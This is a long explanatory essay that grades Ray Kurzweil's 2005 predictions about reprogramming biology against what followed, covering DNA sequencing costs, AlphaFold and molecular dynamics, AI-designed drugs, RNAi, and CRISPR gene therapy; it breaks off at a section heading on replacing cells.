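# Kurzweil's 2005 predictions about simulating and reprogramming biology, and how they turned out

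## What Kurzweil predicted in 2005, and why he expected it

In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that biology would become an information technology, and that people would reprogram their own bodies within a few decades. He was known for inventing machines that work with patterns, including scanners that read any typeface, a device that reads print aloud to blind people, speech recognition systems, and a synthesizer that imitates a grand piano. He dated the "Singularity" to 2045, when he expected machines to redesign themselves so fast that unaided human minds could no longer follow. Medicine matters to this forecast because he expected its advances to come first, and because readers who hoped to see the Singularity would have to live until 2045.

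Most of Kurzweil's biological predictions are in chapter 5, and he supports them all with the same argument. They include simulating proteins and designing drugs on computers, switching genes off, growing young tissue from a patient's skin, and building robots the size of blood cells.

### Why biology should speed up

Kurzweil treats genes as literal software. A cell builds its proteins by reading instructions from its DNA, three letters at a time, and those proteins do nearly all the work of the body. In chapter 5 he puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or only 30 to 100 million after compression removes the repeats, about the size of an ordinary piece of software in 2005. On this view, disease and ageing result from old code that is still running. In *Reprogramming Biology*, a Scientific American article he wrote soon after the book, he remarked that people update the programs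 in their gadgets every few months, while the 23,000 programs in their cells have hardly changed in thousands of years.

By Kurzweil's account, drug discovery was hit or miss for most of its history. Researchers would come across a substance that lowered blood pressure, for example, and doctors would prescribe it without a good model of how it worked. If genes are programs, researchers who can read them and trace each step of a disease can instead choose where to intervene.

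Kurzweil based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the price-performance of any information technology (what a dollar buys in computing, storage or data) improves exponentially and roughly doubles every year. At that rate, price-performance improves about a thousandfold in a decade and a millionfold in two. Asked whether the acceleration extends to biology, Kurzweil answered "Absolutely." On this view, biologists' tools begin to improve at the same rate once biologists handle genes as data.

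Kurzweil expected steady improvement because engineers build each generation of tools with the previous one, so the gains compound. Progress in any one technique eventually slows. But, as Kurzweil argued in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the slowdown pushes researchers to find a successor, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the overall trend continues. He doesn't need to know which successor it will be. He grants that nobody can predict a particular project or company, but compares overall progress to a gas, whose behaviour a physicist can predict very reliably without knowing where any one molecule will go.

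The analogy supports Kurzweil's forecast for medicine less than he wants. The law concerns the cost of handling information, but a cure requires a particular project to work in patients, and he says no one can forecast whether a particular project will succeed. He could reply that enough projects will succeed if enough people try, and in 2010 he counted more than a thousand new drugs and other treatments in development. That would support his forecast only if the projects' success rate or speed improved along with the tools, which the law doesn't guarantee. Kurzweil himself limits the law to information technologies, and so dismisses the trend in men's razors from one blade to two to four. His forecast therefore depends on whether clinical trials improve as microchips do or fall outside the law as razors do.

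### Three revolutions and three bridges

Kurzweil sorted the coming changes into three overlapping revolutions, which he called GNR: genetics (biotechnology in general), nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics (human-level AI). He expected biotechnology, then in its early stages, to peak "in the second decade of this century", when people would be able to "overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow down the aging process". He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, about a decade after biotechnology, and human-level AI to arrive by the end of the 2020s.

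Kurzweil concluded that even biology perfected by biotechnology would perform worse than well-engineered machines, because the connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. So he wanted nanobots, his word for robots the size of blood cells or smaller. They would destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA, and in time take over much of what the organs do.

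The three bridges describe the same sequence from the point of view of a person hoping to live through it. Kurzweil had set them out with the physician Terry Grossman in an earlier book, *Fantastic Voyage*. Bridge one is today's health knowledge, applied aggressively, bridge two is biotechnology, and bridge three is nanotechnology. Each only has to keep the person alive until the next is available. Kurzweil was acting on this plan when he wrote chapter 5 at 56, taking 250 supplement pills a day and half a dozen intravenous treatments a week. Doctors had diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes more than twenty years earlier, and his father had died of heart disease at 58.

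A plan like this depends unusually heavily on timing, because a therapy that works but arrives twenty years late may be no use to the person waiting on bridge one, even though it is a success for medicine.

### The test case: reading DNA

Kurzweil's favourite example from biology is DNA sequencing, the reading of the genetic code letter by letter. He wrote that scientists had needed 14 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. In Scientific American, he wrote that the price of sequencing had halved every year, from $10 per base pair (one letter of the code and its partner) in 1990 to under a penny.

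Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, gives the series up to May 2022. The right-hand column below starts from the cost in October 2005, the autumn the book came out, and halves it every year.

| Date | Actual cost of one human genome | Cost with yearly halving from October 2005 |
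|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | $863,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $216,000 |
| October 2013 | $5,096 | $54,000 |
| February 2017 | $1,176 | $5,300 |
| November 2019 | $989 | $800 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $140 |

For the first two years Kurzweil's curve was too optimistic. The centres then switched to "second-generation" instruments, which read shorter fragments but enormous numbers of them at once. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures reflect these instruments from January 2008. Between October 2007 and October 2011 the price fell by a factor of about 920, halving every five months. Kurzweil's law predicted a thousandfold improvement in a decade, but it took less than six years.

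After that, progress nearly stopped for a while. A genome cost $7,666 in January 2012 and still cost $5,731 in October 2014. Newer machines brought the price to around $1,000, but from October 2011 to May 2022 each halving took nearly three years on average. Kurzweil's projected price fell below the actual price around 2019, and by the last entry a genome cost four times what it would have if the price had halved every year.

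Over the whole period, this is still a very good forecast. The price fell about 24,600-fold between October 2005 and May 2022, or by half every fourteen months. But the decline was not smooth. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that the cost had halved each year since 1990, yet it fell only 13-fold from September 2001 to October 2007, when yearly halving would have produced a 68-fold drop. About ten of the fifteen halvings since the book came out happened in the four years after October 2007. Kurzweil can accommodate this, since he expects one technique to give way to another. But a trend with one steep drop between two slow stretches is a poor guide to when the next drop will come, and the three bridges depend on dates.

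A larger gap separates cheap sequencing from the end of disease. NHGRI's figures for the cost of sequencing a genome include labour, chemicals, machines and the first processing of the data, but not the work of identifying a person's genetic variants and interpreting them. Treatment is a further step. In chapter 5 Kurzweil lists the obstacles that gene therapy faced: the viruses that carry new genes into cells have little room, they can provoke an immune response, and doctors could hardly control where in the patient's DNA the new gene landed. Cheaper sequencing helps researchers find the gene they want to fix, but it doesn't directly solve any of these problems. If the price of reading DNA had been the main obstacle to medical progress, the biotechnology revolution should have run years ahead of Kurzweil's schedule from 2011 onwards.

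### How to grade a prediction

Kurzweil has graded his own earlier predictions generously. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (86% in total), and only three as wrong. Earlier that year, he had counted 108 predictions from the same book and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum.

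Outsiders have given much lower figures. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Their verdicts were 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A colleague recruited a second group through the volunteering site Youtopia, and its verdicts were harsher, at 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Under strict marking, the Kurzweil predictions listed on Wikipedia have scored as low as 7%.

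These numbers are too far apart to all measure the same thing. They differ partly because it is unclear what counts as a single prediction. One of Armstrong's volunteers pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, which was false, and had added that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true. That could be counted as one miss, or as one miss and one hit.

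The rest is mostly wording. Kurzweil had predicted that lifetime patient records "are maintained in computer databases". He marked this correct because he had never said the practice would be common, although only 38% of American office doctors then reported even a partial electronic system. Rennie objects to loopholes of this sort. His best example is what the 1999 book says about cancer, where Kurzweil could point to a fitting passage whatever happened. The main text suggested only that a new class of drugs, which starve tumours of blood vessels, would help to reduce the disease. In a playful dialogue elsewhere in the book, a character from the future tells him that such treatments have ended most cancers as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

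Kurzweil also predicted that "bioengineered treatments" would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease by 2009. He marked this prediction correct, and death rates had indeed fallen. In the United States, they fell by 19% for heart disease between 1999 and 2006, and by 11% for cancer between 1999 and 2007. But he credited mainly better imaging and drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he could call early bioengineering, so the decline largely didn't happen in the way he had predicted. He added that the effect of the new gene-based cancer drugs would show up only in later statistics.

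Almost all of this grading concerns books older than *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2010 Kurzweil graded ten predictions for that year from the 2005 book, but they covered topics such as wearable displays, wireless internet and translation software, and none concerned biology. His 86% and the volunteers' 42% are therefore of little use in judging chapter 5.

Each of Kurzweil's claims needs to be graded separately, by its original wording and date. A claim may have come true on time, come true late, come true by another route, failed, or not be due yet. The death rates are an example of another route, because the result arrived but the technology Kurzweil named did not bring it about. Where he gave no date for a treatment, the fair deadline is that of the revolution it belongs to, which is the end of 2020 for biotechnology and the end of 2029 for nanotechnology. Where he promised something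 that patients would have, a result in mice or a small trial is progress towards the prediction but does not fulfil it.

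## Simulating proteins, drugs and cells

In "Life's Computer", a box in chapter 5, Kurzweil describes how a cell turns a gene into a protein. The last step is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes its three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and most drugs work by fitting into part of it. Kurzweil wrote that nobody could yet simulate folding, because the forces among all the atoms were too complex. But he reported that supercomputers due around 2005 should "have the computational capacity" to do it, and to simulate one protein interacting with another. Researchers could then simulate drugs rapidly, develop them faster and reduce their side effects.

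The part about 2005 concerns only computing capacity. A computer fast enough to simulate protein folding can still get the wrong shape if the physics in its program is slightly inaccurate. The part about drugs has no date, so the 2020 deadline for biotechnology applies.

### Folding a protein atom by atom

The direct way to simulate folding is molecular dynamics. A program starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the force on each atom from a set of approximate formulas called a force field, moves the atoms slightly, and calculates the forces again.

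Each simulation step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that a longer step would overshoot. Simulating a protein that folds in 14 microseconds, which is unusually quick, therefore takes about 14 billion steps, and simulating one that folds in a millisecond takes about a trillion. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra processors can speed up each step but can't run several steps at once.

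IBM planned its Blue Gene supercomputers with this problem in mind. *Grand Challenges*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, gives the target as simulating a protein of 300 amino acids that folds in a millisecond, on a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second. *Protein structure prediction*, a set of teaching notes from Ohio University, describes such a machine as "just powerful enough for the task if no unexpected complications arise". In his question-and-answer page for the book, Kurzweil put the supercomputers of the day at 100 trillion calculations a second, a tenth of the speed IBM planned for this task.

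The breakthrough came from Anton, a supercomputer that the New York company D. E. Shaw Research built solely for molecular dynamics. The longest published simulation of a protein in full atomic detail had covered 10 microseconds and taken more than three months. Anton simulated a millisecond, 100 times as long, in about 100 days, according to Bio-IT World's *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010). That was still nearly nine billion times slower than the protein's actual motion.

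The protein in the millisecond run was already folded, and the researchers watched it shift between shapes. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw et al., 2010) reports simulations of folding itself, using a small protein fragment called FiP35. The fragment started fully stretched out, and after 38 microseconds it had folded to within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the structure known from X-rays. In two more runs of 100 microseconds each, it folded or unfolded 15 times. Folding took 10 microseconds on average, compared with 14 in the laboratory. An earlier group had failed to fold the same fragment in simulation, apparently because of faults in its force field, which more computing time would not have fixed.

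A year later, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, did the same with 12 proteins and a single force field. They recorded more than 400 folding and unfolding events. One of the proteins they first chose did not stay folded, so they replaced it with a closely related one.

Kurzweil's claim about capacity came true about five years late, and only for small proteins. The 12 proteins had between 10 and 80 amino acids, and the researchers picked them because they fold fast. Typical human proteins have several hundred, and many take far longer to fold.

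### AlphaFold's shortcut

A drug designer mostly needs to know a protein's final shape, and can do without a simulation of how it folds. Working out the shape directly from the sequence is called structure prediction. John Jumper, who co-wrote the 2010 Anton paper, went on to lead the work that largely solved this problem at Google's AI company DeepMind.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe their program AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. It takes a protein's sequence and looks up related sequences from other organisms for clues to the protein's shape. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the advance, explains that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

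AlphaFold's neural network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of positions in the protein. It passes information between the two tables through 48 blocks of calculation. It also compares the pairs in triangles, because if position A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A final module turns the tables into coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid. The program then refines its answer by feeding it back through the network.

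The network learned to use these clues from structures determined by experiment. It then trained again on the most confident of its predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. For about two thirds of the proteins, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory results. The organisers declared the problem of predicting structures "largely solved for single proteins" in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020).

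Before AlphaFold, only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the public archive of experimental structures, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. DeepMind has since put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which over 3 million researchers have used. Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

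But AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Its final module treats the amino acids as loose pieces that all start at the same point, and it often breaks the chain while arranging them, which a folding protein can't do. A conventional force field corrects the bonds only at the end, and Jumper and colleagues found that this made the prediction no more accurate. AlphaFold therefore doesn't show how the protein reached its shape, how long that took, or how folding might go wrong. This gap matters because Kurzweil's box also covers misfolded proteins and their suspected role in Alzheimer's disease.

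The goal behind Kurzweil's prediction was achieved by a different method, about fifteen years after the date he gave for the computers. He deserves some credit for the method too, since AlphaFold needed huge numbers of DNA sequences, which were available because sequencing had become so cheap. But it also needed the archive of experimental structures, which covered about 100,000 different proteins, and each structure had taken months or years of laboratory work. Kurzweil passes over this in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In an excerpt, *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, he likens the first AlphaFold to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games, even though AlphaFold depended on human work.

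Kurzweil had also expected computers to simulate proteins interacting. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other, with DNA and RNA, and with small molecules, which include most drugs. It is less reliable for drugs and binding sites unlike those it trained on, which are often the ones drug designers care about most. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent Alphabet, presented a successor, IsoDDE. It is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in a standard test. It also predicts how tightly a drug will bind, more accurately than the best physics-based methods and at a fraction of their cost. In some cases it can predict how a protein changes shape around a drug, or opens a pocket hidden when no drug is there.

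Molecular dynamics is still useful as a source of training data. Sarah Lewis, Tim Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft described a model called BioEmu in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (2025). They trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion. In an hour, BioEmu can generate thousands of the shapes that a protein moves between, using a single graphics chip.

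### Designing a drug and testing it

The best-known test of Kurzweil's drug claim is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to generate molecules that block it. The company went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, which often takes drug companies several years.

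Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). They gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo, and the trial mainly tested safety. Insilico dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

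So rentosertib will have spent far longer in testing than in design. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine also took far longer to test than to design, though Kurzweil cites it as an example of AI's speed. The dates below come from Gigafact, Moderna (2020) and the review *SARS-CoV-2*.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the virus's sequence came out |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
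| January 13 | Moderna settles the vaccine's design | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| July 27 | Phase 3 trial begins | 198 |
| December 18 | US regulator authorizes emergency use | 342 |

The design took two of the 342 days, so a computer that did it instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by two days. Designing it in two days also relied on earlier laboratory work. Researchers had already learned how to hold the spike protein of a related virus, MERS, in the right shape for a vaccine, and *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* describes how Moderna's design built on this.

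Moderna's testing was also exceptionally fast. Kurzweil notes that vaccines used to take five to ten years to develop. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was so widespread that a trial with 30,000 volunteers could show within months whether the vaccine worked. Testing a drug for a slow disease like Alzheimer's takes longer because researchers have to wait for patients on placebo to get worse.

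Faster design would still help a great deal if it produced drugs that failed less often. Kurzweil quotes a figure that only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average.

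The numbers are small, but they fit what the software does. It can design a molecule that binds tightly to its target and little else, which supports Kurzweil's forecast of fewer side effects. It is much harder to know whether blocking that target will make patients better. For a similar reason, Ray Dogum, editor of the trade publication Drug Discovery Online, doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. He writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that there is "simply too much about biology that we still do not understand".

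Drugs designed with AlphaFold's successors have not yet faced this test. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion, and Hassabis said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials". For patients, Kurzweil's drug claim missed its 2020 deadline. Computers have sped up the design of some drugs, but most of the wait for a new medicine remains.

### Replacing trials with simulations

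Kurzweil proposes simulating the trials too. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (2024), he predicts that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce "some key safety and efficacy data in hours". A simulated trial could include far more patients than a real one, with every combination of age, genes and other illnesses. He admits that a simulation might fail to detect that a drug is dangerous, and he expects officials to resist, but he thinks the technology will eventually be accepted.

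Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine* objects that Kurzweil overlooks the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide which drugs people may have. That is a fair point about timing, but a deeper problem is that a simulated patient contains only the biology that its programmers put in or its training data captured. Drugs often fail in phase 2 because of biology nobody knew about, which a simulation built from existing knowledge is likely to miss too.

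Where scientists understand the biology well, regulators have accepted simulations for years. In 2008 the FDA let developers of automatic insulin systems test them on a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. Equations can describe how sugar and insulin affect each other, and researchers could check them against measurements from real patients. A 2022 US law removed the general requirement to test new drugs on animals. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs, and to rely more on computer models and lab-grown human tissue.

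Human trials have changed less. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method that predicts how each patient would do without the new drug, which lets researchers run a trial with fewer people on placebo. The trial still needs real patients in both groups. Even rentosertib, a drug developed by a company that specialises in AI, is going through a conventional phase 3 trial.

Whether Kurzweil's prediction comes true will depend on its wording. In Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, he says that by the end of the decade people will be able to "start the process of augmenting and ultimately replacing" human trials. The European method arguably augments them already. Replacing the trials that show whether a new drug works is a much bigger claim, and he gives no date for when that will be complete.

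### Simulating a whole cell

To predict a drug's side effects, a simulation has to model how the drug affects everything in the body besides its target. Kurzweil expects AI to simulate proteins first, then cells, tissues and whole organs. So far, researchers have simulated only very simple cells.

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012), by Jonathan Karr, Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues, describes the first whole-cell model, which simulates all the main processes of a living cell together. The researchers chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and divided its life into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. They modeled each process separately, and the program combined the results after every simulated second. When they switched off genes one at a time, the model correctly predicted in 79% of cases whether the bacterium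 would survive.

Later work has used an even simpler organism. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute had stripped a related bacterium down to 493 genes, close to the fewest it can live on. Zane Thornburg and colleagues simulated 20 minutes of its life in three dimensions in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022). They have since simulated its whole cell cycle of about 100 minutes in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. The simulated cells double in about the same time as real ones. Both models track molecules and reactions rather than the individual atoms that Anton followed, and they use rates that researchers mostly had to measure or estimate.

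A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and nobody has measured most of the rates that this kind of model would need. Many researchers are therefore trying a method closer to AlphaFold's. They train "virtual cell" models on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, then use them to predict how a drug or genetic edit will change that activity.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). One task was to predict what happens when researchers alter two genes at once. None of the models did better than adding together the effects of altering each gene alone, a method that can't capture any interaction between the two genes.

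Other researchers blame the scoring. In a preprint later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common measures hardly distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one, and that the better models beat simple baselines on measures that do. Even if they are right, predicting how a cell responds to a drug is harder than predicting a protein's shape, as AlphaFold did. A protein usually has one main shape, while a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose, the timing and the cells around it. No archive yet covers those combinations the way the protein archive covered shapes.

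## Rewriting genes and replacing cells

Chapter 5 also describes tools that work on living cells. Doctors would use them to switch off harmful genes, add or rewrite others, and replace worn-out cells with young ones. Kurzweil rarely gave dates for these tools, so the 2020 deadline applies.

### Switching genes off

In the book, Kurzweil calls RNA interference (RNAi) a powerful new tool for silencing genes. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA. An RNAi drug is a short double strand of RNA, about 21 letters long, that matches part of that messenger RNA. Kurzweil wrongly described the strands as DNA. Inside the cell, a cluster of proteins keeps one strand and discards the other. The remaining strand sticks to the matching messenger RNA, and the cluster cuts the messenger RNA in two, then moves on to the next copy. The gene stays intact, so the effect eventually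 wears off.

Getting the RNA into cells was the hard part. Enzymes in the blood quickly break up bare RNA, and the molecule is too large and too strongly charged to pass through a cell's membrane. Alnylam Pharmaceuticals, an RNAi company in Massachusetts, packed it into lipid nanoparticles, balls of fat about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. In the blood these pick up a protein that normally directs cholesterol to the liver, so liver cells take them in. The particles end up in an acidic compartment inside the cell, where the acid gives some of the fats a positive charge. The charged fats disrupt the compartment's wall and let the RNA out. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses similar particles.

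The first RNAi drug, Alnylam's patisiran, won US approval in August 2018. It treats an inherited disease in which a faulty protein from the liver builds up and damages the nerves. In a trial of 225 patients, nerve damage had eased after 18 months in 56% of those on the drug and 4% of those on placebo. The list price was $450,000 a year.

Chemists later found that they could deliver the RNA to the liver without a nanoparticle by attaching it to a sugar that liver cells take up. That made RNAi practical for common conditions, because patients need only an occasional injection under the skin. One such drug, inclisiran, roughly halves LDL ("bad") cholesterol with two maintenance injections a year. European regulators approved it in December 2020, just within Kurzweil's deadline.

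Fidler (2026) reports in *With FDA nod, Regeneron brings an RNAi drug to autoimmune disease* that the FDA approved another RNAi drug, Livsayis, on November 18, 2026. It treats myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and has a list price of $410,000 a year. In two phase 3 trials, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals found that its drug plozasiran cut very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, by 79% and 81% compared with placebo. Alnylam's zilebesiran, a drug for high blood pressure, missed its main goal in a phase 2 trial, but the company went ahead with a larger trial, according to ConsultantLive's *Zilebesiran, RNAi for Hypertension, Heads to Phase 3 Cardiovascular Outcomes Trial*.

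So RNAi reached patients on time, but most of the approved drugs silence genes in the liver, while Kurzweil had stressed viruses and cancer. RNAi drugs are only now starting to reach other organs. In healthy volunteers, an injected drug from Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals crossed into the brain and lowered tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, by an average of 73% in the spinal fluid. This result doesn't show whether lowering tau helps patients.

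### The fat insulin receptor gene

Kurzweil's favourite use for RNAi was to let people eat freely and stay slim. He wanted to silence the fat insulin receptor gene, which he described as an old program for holding on to every calorie. In his account, mice without this gene in their fat cells ate far more, stayed lean and lived 18% longer. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, expected drugs with this effect within 50 years. Kurzweil (2006) recalled telling him they would take 5 to 10 years.

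The mice were weaker evidence than this suggests. Matthias Blüher, Barbara Kahn and Ronald Kahn, who reported the 18% figure in 2003, found that the mice ate a normal amount, which was a lot only relative to their size. The mice also lacked the gene from early in life, whereas a drug would have to silence it in adults. When Ronald Kahn's laboratory later removed the gene from fat cells more thoroughly, the mice lost most of their fat tissue and developed diabetes and fatty livers. Fat cells that can't respond to insulin can't store fat safely, so it ends up in other organs.

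Today's RNAi obesity trials target different genes. Arrowhead is testing one drug against ALK7, a receptor on fat cells that helps control fat storage, and another against INHBE, a liver gene whose protein acts on the same pathway. The company gives them alongside tirzepatide, Eli Lilly's weight-loss drug, to people with both obesity and type 2 diabetes. In January, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that four patients on the INHBE drug and tirzepatide had lost 9.4% of their weight in 16 weeks, compared with 4.8% for five patients on tirzepatide and a placebo.

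The ALK7 results followed in December. Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that patients taking the drug with a low dose of tirzepatide lost an average of about 11% of their weight after 24 weeks and 12% after 36 weeks, compared with 5% and 7% on low-dose tirzepatide alone. In an earlier trial, patients with diabetes lost about 15% in 72 weeks on the highest dose of tirzepatide alone. The new drugs may be more useful for changing the proportions of fat and muscle that people lose. Jensen (2026) notes in *Arrowhead details updated data for RNAi obesity drug* that existing treatments can take off too much muscle along with the fat. Wave Life Sciences tested a rival INHBE drug on its own and found that gains in lean tissue offset the loss of fat, according to Fierce Biotech's *Arrowhead takes aim at obesity market with early data*.

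Tirzepatide comes closer to what Kurzweil promised than any RNAi drug does. It mimics two gut hormones, and millions of people now take it or similar medicines. These drugs are a late and partial success by a different method, since patients stay slim by feeling less hungry and eating less.

### Adding and rewriting genes

Kurzweil called somatic gene therapy, which adds or changes genes in a patient's body cells so that the change is not inherited, the "holy grail". He promised "designer baby boomers", adults who would block harmful genes and add ones that slow or reverse ageing. He thought the main obstacle was placing and monitoring the new gene. French doctors had already seen the danger when they used a virus to give working immune systems to children born without one. In some children, the new gene landed beside a gene that drives cell growth and caused leukaemia. Kurzweil's question-and-answer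 page was too optimistic in describing the placement problem as already overcome.

The first gene therapies approved in the US for inherited diseases mostly avoided the problem, because they use a virus that usually leaves the new gene in the cell's nucleus but outside the chromosomes. The FDA approved Luxturna, for a rare form of blindness, in 2017, and Zolgensma, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants, in 2019. A gene outside the chromosomes works well in cells that rarely divide, such as those of the eye and nerves, but dividing cells gradually lose it.

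CRISPR gene editing, which appeared seven years after the book, lets researchers choose where to change the DNA. They design a piece of RNA about 20 letters long that matches the target sequence. It guides an enzyme called Cas9 to that spot, and Cas9 cuts both strands. The cell's error-prone repair usually disables the gene, but researchers can also supply a new sequence for the cell to copy in. CRISPR fits Kurzweil's software analogy well because each new target requires only a new guide, whereas earlier gene-cutting tools required a newly engineered protein.

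Base editing, which David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2016, uses a weakened Cas9 that finds the target without cutting through both DNA strands. A second enzyme then chemically converts one DNA letter into another. In both base editing and standard CRISPR editing, the guide can also lead the enzyme to similar sequences elsewhere in the genome.

Regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment to be cleared, in late 2023. It treats sickle cell disease and a related anaemia. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, and a laboratory disables the switch that turns off fetal haemoglobin, a healthy form of the oxygen-carrying protein that people normally stop making after birth. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the old bone marrow, and doctors return the edited cells. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of 31 patients went at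 least a year without a severe pain crisis. The US list price is $2.2 million, and by September 2025 only about 40 people had received the treatment outside trials.

KJ Muldoon's treatment came even closer to rewriting code. He was born in Pennsylvania in 2024 with a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of affected babies. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues designed a base editor for his mutation within six months. They gave it to him in three doses between February and April 2025, inside lipid nanoparticles like those that RNAi had made practical. Afterwards he could eat more protein on half as much medication, and he went home in June. The doctors didn't risk a liver biopsy, so nobody knows how many cells were corrected. The team compared the cost to that of a liver transplant, around $800,000. In February 2026 the FDA published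 draft guidance on approving such individual treatments without conventional large trials.

Researchers have also begun editing genes to reduce a common risk, high cholesterol. In April 2025 Verve Therapeutics reported on 14 patients who had received one infusion of a base editor that disables a gene that raises cholesterol. At the highest dose, LDL cholesterol fell by 53% on average. Inclisiran silences the same gene, but its effect fades, while an edit should last for life, and any harm it causes may too. Later that year a patient died after severe liver damage in a trial of another company's CRISPR treatment for the disease that patisiran treats. The FDA halted that company's trials and let one of them resume in January 2026.

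This risk explains much of the gap between gene therapy and Kurzweil's designer baby boomers. A baby with a deadly liver disorder has much more to gain from an experimental edit than a healthy 60-year-old does. Even Verve's patients had inherited high cholesterol or early heart disease. Ageing is also a much harder target than a single mutation. Kurzweil himself thought it involved up to a few hundred genes. Gene therapy for rare diseases arrived on time, but rewriting the genes of healthy adults missed the 2020 deadline, and Casgevy and KJ's editor don't bring it much closer.

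Prices have not behaved like those of an information technology either. Luxturna cost $850,000 when it came out, Zolgensma $2.1 million, and Lenmeldy, a 2024 treatment for a fatal childhood brain disease, $4.25 million. These are list prices for very small groups of patients and are a poor guide to manufacturing costs. But they rose fivefold in about six years, while the cost of reading a genome fell.

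### Replacing worn-out cells

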